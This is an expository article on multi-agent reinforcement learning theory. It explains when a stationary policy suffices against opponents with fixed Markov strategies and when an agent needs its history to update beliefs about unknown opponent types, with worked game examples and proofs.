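# History-Dependent and Stationary Policies Against Opponents with Fixed Markov Strategies

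## What may a policy depend on?

Reinforcement learning researchers call an agent's rule for choosing its actions a policy, and game theorists call it a strategy. A stationary policy depends only on the current situation. For example, a driver might always give way at a certain junction. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, as when a driver gives way only to cars that have already cut in once.

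In work on agents that predict the behaviour of others, the agent that the designer controls often remembers the whole encounter and may act on any part of it, while the other agents follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state. This is partly for convenience. Albrecht and Stone (2018) noted in their survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the extra work of tracking changes in it. Against such opponents, memory sometimes doesn't help, and sometimes the agent can't play well without it. Which case applies depends on some exact definitions.

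### The stochastic game

The standard model is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which many computer scientists call a Markov game. It has these parts:

- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set $S$ of states, for instance the positions of all the cars on a stretch of road;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions. One action from every agent makes a joint action $a = (a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. $A$ is the set of joint actions;
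- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- for each agent, a reward function $R_i(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In *The Modified Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2018), all the agents learn the current state, each chooses an action, the joint action becomes public, and the transition function produces the next state. A match is one run of this process from start to end. Every agent observes the states and past actions, so the only thing it may have to guess about the others is how they choose their actions.

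Albrecht and Stone call the agent that makes the predictions the modelling agent. The other agents are usually called "opponents", a term that dates from early work on games such as chess, though they may well have the same goals as the modelling agent.

The history at time $t$ is the record of all states and joint actions up to that point:

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t).$$

The return is the discounted sum of an agent's rewards over the match. If agent $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, its expected return from starting state $s$ is

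$$u_i(s; \pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Without discounting, the expected total is also 10 if the match has a 90% chance of continuing after each step, so one can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the match continues.

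A best response is a policy with the highest expected return against given opponents. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, set a condition that amounts to

$$u_i(s; \pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \max_{\sigma}\, u_i(s; \sigma, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The maximum is over all history-dependent policies $\sigma$, so a simple policy is a best response only if no policy that uses memory can beat it. A best response must also reach this maximum from every starting state. By this standard, some pairs of policies cannot be ranked, because each does better than the other from some starting state.

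### Two small games

A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state, so the agents play the same round every time and the history is just a list of past joint actions. Two repeated games are enough to illustrate most of the theory.

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The modelling agent receives +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and the opponent receives the opposite. Suppose the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7 in every round, whatever has happened before. Showing heads earns the modelling agent $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ per round on average, and showing tails earns −0.4. Always showing heads is therefore a best response, with an expected discounted total of 4 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.5 instead, every policy earns 0 on average, so every policy is a best response.

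In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the modelling agent's payoff first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives an agent a higher reward than cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Over a long match, though, two agents who keep cooperating receive 30 each, while two who keep defecting receive 10 each, again with $\gamma = 0.9$.

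### Four kinds of policy

Let $\Delta(A_i)$ be the set of probability distributions over agent $i$'s actions, $H$ the set of all finite records of past states and joint actions, and $H^{\le K}$ the set of records that cover at most $K$ rounds. A policy for agent $i$ is a function into $\Delta(A_i)$, and the policy classes differ only in the function's input.

| Class | Function | What it depends on |
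|---|---|---|
| Stationary | $\pi_i : S \to \Delta(A_i)$ | the current state |
| Markov | $\pi_i : S \times \mathbb{N} \to \Delta(A_i)$ | the current state and the time step |
| $K$-memory | $\pi_i : H^{\le K} \times S \to \Delta(A_i)$ | the current state and the last $K$ rounds |
| History-dependent | $\pi_i : H \times S \to \Delta(A_i)$ | the current state and everything before it |

A stationary policy is a $K$-memory policy with $K = 0$. A policy with a longer memory can ignore the oldest entries, so every $K$-memory policy is also a $K'$-memory policy for any $K' > K$. All of these policies are history-dependent. Zhu and Lin write this as a chain of inclusions, with the stationary policies as the smallest class.

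Markov policies, which may also depend on the round number, are not part of that chain. They include the stationary policies and are themselves history-dependent, but they neither contain the $K$-memory policies nor are contained in them. The best-known 1-memory policy is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. No Markov policy can reproduce it, because the round number carries no information about what the opponent just did. Conversely, no $K$-memory policy can reproduce the Markov policy that defects in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and cooperates in all others. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the gaps between defections eventually grow longer than any fixed $K$. The last $K$ rounds then look the same just before a defection as they do in the middle of a gap, so a $K$-memory policy must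 choose its action in the same way in both cases.

Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, make the same point about a broader family, the finite automata. A finite automaton is a policy that keeps one of finitely many internal states and updates it after each round. In a repeated game, any $K$-memory policy can be written as a finite automaton with an internal state for each possible recent record. Some finite automata are not $K$-memory policies for any $K$, such as the one that cooperates until the opponent's second defection and defects from then on. Three internal states are enough for it (no defections yet, one, two or more), but a window of fixed length no longer includes the first defection once enough rounds have passed.

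Memory also changes which outcomes the agents can sustain. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others. Zhu and Lin point out that if both players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma use stationary policies, the only Nash equilibrium is constant defection, but two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and are also in equilibrium. With the payoffs in the table, the tit-for-tat pair is in equilibrium only if $\gamma$ is at least 2/3, because below that a player could gain by alternating between defection and cooperation.

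### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each possible input, so the number of such policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of inputs. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma each have one state, two actions per agent and four joint actions, which makes them about as small as a game can be.

| Class | Policies in a 3-round match | Policies in a 10-round match |
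|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2 | 2 |
| Markov | 8 | 1,024 |
| 1-memory | 32 | 32 |
| 2-memory | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 |
| History-dependent | 2,097,152 | a number with 105,218 digits |

The 1-memory count comes from five inputs, namely the four possible previous rounds and the empty record at the start. With a memory of two rounds there are $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ inputs and $2^{21}$ policies. In a three-round match, two rounds of memory cover the whole past, so the last two entries in that column agree. Over ten rounds, there are 349,525 possible histories on which a move could depend, and therefore $2^{349,525}$ full-history policies. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, gives smaller counts of 16, 65,536 and about $1.84 \times 10^{19}$ for memories of one, two and three rounds, because it leaves out the opening moves, when the record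 is shorter than the memory.

Adding states increases the number of policies further. With two states and the same two actions for each player, there are 4 stationary policies, 262,144 policies with one round of memory, and about $8.9 \times 10^{43}$ with two.

These are only the deterministic policies. Once an agent may randomise, every class is infinite, but a stationary policy is still a short list of numbers, one probability distribution per state, while a history-dependent policy for an endless match is an infinite list. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) note in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that the usual theorem on the existence of equilibria doesn't apply to the space of such infinite policies. Even so, Fink and Takahashi proved separately in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies.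 According to Zhu and Lin, this result is largely why work on multi-agent learning has concentrated on the stationary class.

### "Markov" and "stationary" in the literature

Authors use these terms differently, and the difference can change what a theorem claims. As in the table of classes, Grand-Clément and Vieille call a strategy "Markovian" if it depends on the state and the stage, and stationary if it depends only on the state. Ozdaglar and colleagues likewise call a Markov strategy stationary if it does not vary with the stage. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), Liu, Wang and Jin define a Markov policy as a list of functions, one for each step of a fixed-length match, so it may act differently in the same state at steps 1 and 9. Their introduction, however, describes Markov policies simply as those that depend on the state at the current step. They call history-dependent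 policies "general policies", and *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) calls the same class "general (non-Markov)".

Albrecht and Stone report that the literature on modelling other agents often uses "fixed", "stationary" and "non-learning" more loosely, to describe an agent that acts only on its most recent observation. In their set-up, that observation may include the other agents' previous actions. By that standard tit-for-tat counts as fixed and "Markovian", although it is not stationary in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the single state contains no record of the last round. The everyday sense of "stationary" causes the same confusion, because tit-for-tat's rule never changes during a match.

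### One agent remembers, the others do not

The uneven combination of policy classes appears in its plainest form in a paper for the 2025 conference on autonomous agents, AAMAS. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, consider an agent that must plan among others about whom it has no prior information, such as a self-driving car that shares the road with human drivers and with other companies' software. It is aware of its own rewards only. For simplicity, they say, they assume perfect recall, meaning that the agent can remember every past state and joint action of the match. Its policy may use all of it:

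$$\pi_i : H \times S \to \Delta(A_i).$$

For each opponent $j$ the agent has a finite set $\Pi_j$ of candidate policies, the opponent types. Every type is stationary:

$$\pi_j : S \to \Delta(A_j), \qquad \pi_j \in \Pi_j.$$

The opponent follows one of these types for the whole match, and the modelling agent doesn't know which. The agent starts with a belief, which gives a probability for each type, and revises it while watching the opponent act.

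In their experiments, for example, agents move around a grid, each towards a goal cell that the modelling agent can't see, and collisions are penalised. The modelling agent considers one type per empty cell for each opponent. An opponent of a given type heads for that cell by a shortest path, with a small chance of a random step. The smallest map, with two agents, has 30 types for the one opponent. The largest, with 50 agents, has 818 types for each of the other 49.

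The modelling agent treats the opponent's policy as drawn once, before the match. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy and distinguish it from a behavioural strategy, which randomises afresh at each decision. In matching pennies, for example, one opponent might toss a coin before the match and show the result in every round, while another might toss a coin before each round. Both show heads in the first round with probability one half, but after that round the first opponent is completely predictable and the second is as unpredictable as before.

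Zhu and Lin call the restriction on the opponents "a strong assumption" because such opponents ignore the past and do not learn or evolve during play. In their paper on constant-memory strategies, they call it "too strong" for real situations in which an agent knows little about the others.

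## Why is a stationary response enough when the opponents' policies are known?

If the modelling agent knows the stationary policy each opponent follows, it gains nothing by remembering the match, because some stationary policy does as well as any policy that uses the history. Each opponent chooses actions with known probabilities that depend only on the current state, so the agent can treat the opponents as part of the environment when it plans.

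### Folding the opponents into the environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a stochastic game with only one agent. To turn a stochastic game into an MDP for agent $i$, fix a stationary policy $\pi_j$ for every opponent $j$ and average over what the opponents will do. If they randomise independently of one another, they choose the joint action $a_{-i}$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) = \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

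The induced MDP keeps the states and the discount factor of the game, and its actions are agent $i$'s own. Its transitions and rewards are averages:

$$\bar T(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}), \qquad \bar R(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

For this to be a valid MDP, the new transition probabilities must sum to 1. They do, because the original probabilities sum to 1 over $s'$ for each $a_{-i}$, which leaves $\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) = 1$.

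The next state must also depend on the past only through the current state and the agent's action. Given a full history $h_t$ that ends in $s_t$, the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a_i$ is

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i} \mid h_t)\, T(s' \mid s_t, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Every opponent chooses actions based only on $s_t$, so $\Pr(a_{-i} \mid h_t) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s_t)$. The construction uses the opponents' stationarity only in this step.

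As an example, take two drivers who face each other across a single-lane bridge. At each step both choose to go or to wait. If only the modelling agent goes, it crosses, receives 10 and has nothing more to gain. If only the other driver goes, the bridge is clear and the agent can cross at the next step for 10. If both go, they have to brake and reverse, which costs the agent 10 and leaves them where they started. If both wait, nothing happens. While the bridge is contested, the other driver goes with probability 0.3 at every step. The agent's two actions on the contested bridge then look like this:

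| Agent's action | Expected reward | Still contested | Clear | Across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The other driver has disappeared from the problem, except as a source of the probabilities.

Researchers routinely use this reduction. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) uses it to justify studying only stationary policies. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies it in a training method that builds a collection of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to the current mix. In each round, the method fixes the opponents' policies, treats them as part of the environment and solves the resulting MDP.

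### Why memory can't beat the greedy policy

Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ with a stationary policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \bar R(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar T(s' \mid s, a_i)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The equation has exactly one solution. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for $V^*$ multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeated substitution makes every guess converge to the same function. The greedy policy picks an action that attains the maximum in each state. It is stationary and needs no randomness, since the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values and can't exceed the best of them.

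On the bridge with $\gamma = 0.9$, a clear bridge is worth 10. For the contested bridge the equation is

$$V = \max\{\,4 + 0.27V,\;\; 0.9\,(3 + 0.7V)\,\},$$

and waiting wins, with $V = 2.7/0.37 \approx 7.30$. Going once and waiting from then on is worth only 5.97, although going has the higher immediate reward.

Now let $\sigma$ be any history-dependent policy. Whatever history led to $s_t$, and whatever action $a_t$ the policy then takes, the Bellman equation implies

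$$\bar R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t] \le V^*(s_t).$$

So the expected reward at step $t$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_t)] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]$. Multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and add up the first $n$ steps. Everything in the middle cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \bar R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le V^*(s_0) - \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)].$$

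If rewards are bounded, $V^*$ is bounded too, and the last term vanishes as $n$ grows. Therefore no policy, with or without memory, can earn more than $V^*(s_0)$. The greedy policy turns every inequality into an equality, so it reaches the bound from every starting state, as the definition of a best response requires. Zhu and Lin reach the same conclusion by applying standard MDP theory to the induced MDP.

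The proof also shows how much every other policy loses. The gap between the two sides of the first inequality is what the agent loses by taking $a_t$ in $s_t$, and a policy's total loss is the expected discounted sum of these gaps. For example, suppose an impatient driver waits three times and then goes at every step until across. The three waits lose nothing, but each attempt to go loses $7.30 - 5.97 = 1.33$. After discounting and allowing for the chance that the bridge has cleared by then, the total loss is 0.45, so the driver earns 6.84.

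This accounting shows that the best responses from a given start are exactly the policies that lose nothing after any history that can arise. At least one of them is always stationary, but others may depend on history. If the other driver went with probability of about 0.23 instead of 0.3, going and waiting would be worth the same, and the impatient driver's policy would be a best response although it counts steps. There can also be many stationary best responses. Solan notes that they form a convex set, so blending the action probabilities of two of them gives another. The theorem establishes that a stationary response is enough, but an agent that has another reason to use its memory, such as doubt about whether the opponent is really stationary, can sometimes do so and still play a best response.

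Best responses to known opponents also differ from equilibrium play. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a zero-sum game with $\gamma = 0.9$ switches between two states at every step, whatever the players do. They play matching pennies in one state and a different two-by-two game in the other. In equilibrium both players randomise in both states, and the row player can guarantee 4.74 starting from the matching-pennies state. If the column player is instead known to choose its first action with probability 0.25 in both states, the row player's better action in the induced MDP has an expected reward of 0.5 in matching pennies and 2.25 in the other state. Always taking the better action, without randomising, gives an expected discounted return of 13.29 from the same starting state.

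### The same visits without the memory

There is a second proof, and it covers more than the best policies. For any history-dependent policy, good or bad, some stationary policy earns exactly the same return from the same start. The link between them is the occupancy, which counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^\sigma(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big].$$

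A policy's return is the sum of $\mu^\sigma(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return, whatever the rewards are.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, construct the matching policy by choosing each action as often as $\sigma$ does on average in that state:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu^\sigma(s,a)}{\mu^\sigma(s)}, \qquad \mu^\sigma(s) = \sum_a \mu^\sigma(s,a).$$

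It may do anything in states that $\sigma$ never visits. To see that the occupancies agree when there are finitely many states, note that every visit to a state $s'$ is either the start of the match or follows a visit somewhere else one step earlier. With $p_0$ for the starting probabilities,

$$\mu^\sigma(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu^\sigma(s,a)\, \bar T(s' \mid s,a).$$

This holds even though $\sigma$ uses the history, because the next state depends only on $s$ and $a$. Replacing $\mu^\sigma(s,a)$ by $\mu^\sigma(s)\,\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a linear system with one equation and one unknown per state. The visits of $\tilde\pi$ satisfy the same system, and for $\gamma < 1$ its solution is unique, so the two policies visit every state equally often. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same argument to replace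 a history-dependent policy by a stationary one.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the construction with a process that has one state and two actions. One action loops back to the state, and the other ends the match. Consider the policy that loops twice and then stops, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It needs memory, or at least a clock, because it behaves differently on its third visit to the same state. Its discounted visits are

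- $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ to the state;
- $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ to the loop action;
- $0.81$ to the stop action.

On every visit, the matching stationary policy loops with probability $1.9/2.71 \approx 0.70$ and otherwise stops. Its expected discounted number of loops is $0.7011/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.7011) = 1.9$, the same as before. If each loop gives a reward of 1 and stopping gives 0, both policies have an expected discounted reward of 1.9.

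Single matches look quite different under the two policies, though:

| Loops before stopping | Loop twice, then stop | Matching stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 21% |
| 2 | 100% | 15% |
| 3 or more | 0% | 34% |

Even the undiscounted average number of loops differs. It is 2.35 for the stationary policy, because discounting gives that policy's occasional long runs less weight. The match also holds only for the discount factor used to construct the stationary policy. Without discounting, the policy would have to loop with probability 2/3 to match.

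Solan also states the equivalence only for a given initial state, and the matching policy may differ from one initial state to another. But the greedy policy from the Bellman equation, used in the first proof, is a best response from every initial state.

The result is older than the 2022 paper, which traced it to unpublished lecture notes and reported no known formal proof. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) credits the discounted case to Vivek Borkar. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) builds on a version that Borkar published in 1988.

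Feinberg and colleagues need this result for problems with side conditions, where the agent must maximise one return while keeping others above given levels. A stationary policy is still enough, because the matching policy reproduces all the returns at once, but it may have to randomise. Suppose the looping agent earns 1 and uses one unit of fuel per loop, and may use at most 1.9 units of discounted fuel. If it stops at once, it earns nothing, and if it loops forever, it uses 10 discounted units, which is over the limit. These are the only deterministic stationary policies. Looping with probability about 0.70 at each step keeps within the limit and earns the full 1.9.

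Planning can also be written as a linear programme over occupancies, since both the return and the visit equations are linear in $\mu$. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes finding the best occupancy first and then recovering the policy by dividing, as above.

### What the theorem needs

Both proofs use a discounted sum of rewards over a match without a fixed end. With constant discounting, the rest of the match looks the same from every step, so the agent doesn't need to know the time. It does when the match has a fixed last step. If the drivers on the bridge have only one step left, the agent should go, because waiting helps only if there are later steps. With two or more steps left, it should wait. The best policy for a three-step match is therefore to wait twice and then go, which earns 5.99, compared with 5.37 for always going and 4.40 for always waiting.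 The agent needs to know the step number, but it still doesn't need to remember what the other driver did. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, note that a policy based on the state and the step number is enough for finite matches and for any infinite weighted sum of stage rewards whose weights add up to 1.

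When an agent cares about the long-run average reward, a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal if there are finitely many states and actions. An agent that combines discounted and long-run average reward may have no best policy, even if it can remember the full history. In one example, the agent collects 1 per step until it switches, gets 0 for the step in which it switches, and collects 1.5 per step from then on. If half the weight is on the discounted sum and half on the long-run average, switching at any time is better than never switching, but switching one step later is always better still.

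A stationary response may not be enough when there are infinitely many states. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, discuss an example with states $1, 2, 3, \dots$ in which the agent can either stay in state $i$ for a reward of $1 - 1/i$ or climb to the next state for a reward of 0. A deterministic stationary policy either climbs forever and averages 0, or settles at some $i$ and averages $1 - 1/i$. An agent that counts its stays, and climbs after staying $i$ times in state $i$, averages 1 in the long run. Randomising can replace the counting in this example, since a stationary policy that climbs with probability $1/i$ from state $i$ also averages 1 in the long run. That isn't always possible. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, found a process with countably many states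 whose best rule is non-stationary and beats every stationary one. For some objectives on the long-run total or average reward, *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) proves that even a step counter plus any finite amount of memory doesn't get the agent close to the optimum. These problems can't arise in a finite stochastic game with stationary opponents, because the induced MDP has the same finite set of states. They matter for games whose state includes an unbounded quantity, such as the length of a queue.

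The objective must also be an expected sum of rewards. If it instead depends on the distribution of the total reward in a match, the agent may need memory even in a stationary environment. In a test problem from *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1, an even gamble on 0 or 3, and nothing. To maximize its chance of a total of at least 2, the agent should take the sure 1 after +1 and gamble after −1, which succeeds with probability 0.75. A policy that ignores the first reward succeeds with probability 0.5, whether it takes the sure 1 or the gamble.

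In the paper's experiment, history-dependent policies did better than stationary ones under a utility function that was neither affine nor exponential, but not under an exponential one. With an exponential utility, past rewards only multiply the value of later rewards, so they don't change which action is best. When past rewards do affect the choice, the agent can add their running total to the state.

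The same problem arises when the agent wants to visit the states evenly within one run. Matching a history-dependent policy's occupancy doesn't help, because occupancy determines only averages over many runs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the best policies for such single-run objectives are deterministic and history-dependent, and *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) proves that history-dependent policies can also be strictly better than stationary ones with discounting.

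The condition that matters most in games is that the opponents don't react to past play. Against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.5$, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 6.67, while the best stationary policy, which cooperates with probability one half in every round, earns 6.25. The second check on the induced MDP fails because the opponent's next move depends on the last round, which the game's single state doesn't record. If the opponents remember only the last $K$ rounds, Zhu and Lin prove that adding those rounds to the state makes the construction work again. If the opponents learn, the averaged transitions and rewards change during play, so there is no fixed Bellman equation to solve. Discounted two-player zero-sum games are a partial exception, because when both sides play optimally, neither can gain from a policy that uses the time or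 the history, according to *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025).

Finally, the agent has to know the opponents' policies, since it can't compute the averages without them. If it knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and wants the best worst-case return, the best policy may have to depend on the history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows this with an example in which later decisions depend on the first transition. A version of the Bellman equation still holds if the uncertainty is separate for each state and action, so that what the agent sees in one state gives it no information about another. A list of opponent types rarely has that property, because what an opponent does in one state is evidence of its type, and so of what it will do in other states.

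## Why does the agent need its history when it does not know whom it faces?

When the agent knows only that its opponent follows one of several stationary policies, the opponent's past moves are evidence about its next ones, even though the opponent itself ignores the past. An agent that discards this evidence can miss nearly all of the available reward.

An agent plays matching pennies with $\gamma = 0.9$ against an opponent that shows either heads in every round or tails in every round, each with probability one half. Always showing heads earns 10 against one type and −10 against the other, which averages 0. Any other rule that ignores the opponent's coins also averages 0 in every round, even if it depends on the round number. An agent that remembers the first round can guess once and then copy the opponent's first coin in every later round. It earns $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ on average,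 1 less than it would earn if it knew the type from the start.

### A family of MDPs with a hidden index

Let $\theta$ stand for a combination of types, one for each opponent, and let $\pi^\theta_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ be the probability that opponents of these types choose $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. Each $\theta$ induces its own MDP, which the agent could solve if it knew $\theta$. These MDPs share states and actions but differ in their transitions and rewards. The match starts with a random draw of $\theta$ from $b_0$, and the agent plays in the corresponding MDP to the end without knowing which one it is. Zhu and Lin call this a contextual MDP with an unobserved context, and other authors call it a latent MDP.

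The problem is partially observable because its full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$ and the agent sees only $s$. Garrido-Merchán points out that game theorists use the same approach. In 1967 John Harsanyi turned games in which players don't know each other's characteristics into games that begin with a random draw of those characteristics.

Conversely, Liu and colleagues turn any latent MDP into a game against an opponent that secretly draws its type before the first step. They split each step of the latent MDP into two. In the first, the game records the learner's state and action. In the second, the opponent's action is the next state and reward, drawn with the hidden MDP's probabilities, so the learner finds out nothing extra by watching the opponent. Zhu and Lin give a similar construction, but when there are no more contexts than states, their opponent always plays an action unique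 to the context, so an agent that sees joint actions could identify the context after one round.

The hidden index breaks the induced MDP at the step that relied on the opponents' stationarity. The probability of the opponents' next action, given the history, is now

$$\Pr(a_{-i} \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\, \pi^\theta_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s_t),$$

where $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability of $\theta$ given everything the agent has seen. Two histories that end in the same state can lead to different predictions, so the state alone no longer determines what the agent should expect.

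### Updating the belief

After the opponents choose $a_{-i}$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the probability with which that type would have made this choice, and rescales:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi^\theta_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^{\theta'}_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, b_t(\theta')}.$$

The next state doesn't appear in the formula because it gives no further evidence about the opponent's type. Once the agent knows the joint action, the transition probabilities are the same for every type.

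Applying the rule repeatedly from the start of the match gives

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_0(\theta) \prod_{s,\, a_{-i}} \pi^\theta_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)^{N_t(s, a_{-i})},$$

where $N_t(s, a_{-i})$ counts how often the opponents have chosen $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. The order of events drops out. It does so only because every type is stationary. If a type's behaviour changed with the time step, the agent would also need to know when each action took place.

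If the agent's initial beliefs about different opponents are independent, they stay independent, because the opponents randomise separately. On one of Zhu and Lin's maps, the modelling agent faces three opponents with 85 possible types each, so it needs to store only three lists of 85 probabilities instead of one probability for each of the 614,125 combinations of types.

The formula fails if no type could have made the observed moves. An agent that considers only "always heads" and "always tails" has no valid belief after seeing one of each. Zhu and Lin avoid this by giving every type a small chance of a random move. They also consider a variant that raises each product in the formula to the power $1/\beta$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule and is the only choice that yields the correct probabilities. Values near 0 put nearly all the weight on the most likely type.

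In the long run, the agent's belief predicts the opponent's play well, provided the agent hasn't ruled out the truth. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed for repeated games that Bayesian updating leads to accurate prediction of future play if the initial beliefs are compatible with the players' actual strategies. According to *Belief Learning*, a Palgrave reference entry, giving the opponent's true strategy any positive probability is enough. But the accuracy covers only what actually happens in the match, so the agent may remain wrong forever about how the opponent would answer a move the agent never makes.

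### Planning over states and beliefs

Since the prediction above depends on the history only through $s_t$ and $b_t$, the agent can treat the pair $(s, b)$ as the state of a new MDP. Write $b'$ for the belief that follows from $b$ when the opponents choose $a_{-i}$ in $s$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s, b) = \max_{a_i} \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi^\theta_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \Big[ R_i(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s', b') \Big].$$

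This equation looks like the one for known opponents, except that the agent averages over types and the belief changes along with the state. The earlier proof that no history-dependent policy can beat the greedy one applies to this MDP with $(s,b)$ in place of $s$. The agent can take the same action after any two histories that lead to the same state and belief, so it can discard the rest of the record. The best response depends on history through the belief, but it is stationary in $(s,b)$.

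The enlarged state space is infinite, since a belief can be any probability distribution over types. With discounting, bounded rewards and finitely many actions, an optimal stationary policy still exists, but it is much harder to compute. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The agent can't avoid the beliefs by planning over the visible states alone, since value iteration works only on beliefs in such problems, as *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) notes. Value iteration solves an MDP by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation.

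Matching pennies is simple enough to solve by hand. Let $b$ be the probability of the "always heads" type. Showing heads earns $2b - 1$ in the current round, and showing tails earns $1 - 2b$. Whatever the agent does, it then sees the opponent's coin and knows the type, and from the next round on it earns 1 per round, which is worth 9 now. Therefore

$$V^*(b) = 9 + |2b - 1|.$$

The value is 9 at $b = 1/2$ and rises linearly to 10 at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$. Garrido-Merchán credits Smallwood and Sondik (1973) with the general result that, over any finite number of steps, the optimal value is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the belief. Such a function is convex, so getting more information before acting can't lower the agent's value on average.

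### When the evidence comes slowly

In the example so far, one round reveals the opponent's type, so an agent that remembers only the last round can do as well as one with perfect recall by copying the opponent's last coin. Now suppose the two types show heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. Knowing the type would then add 0.2 to the expected payoff per round, or 2 in total.

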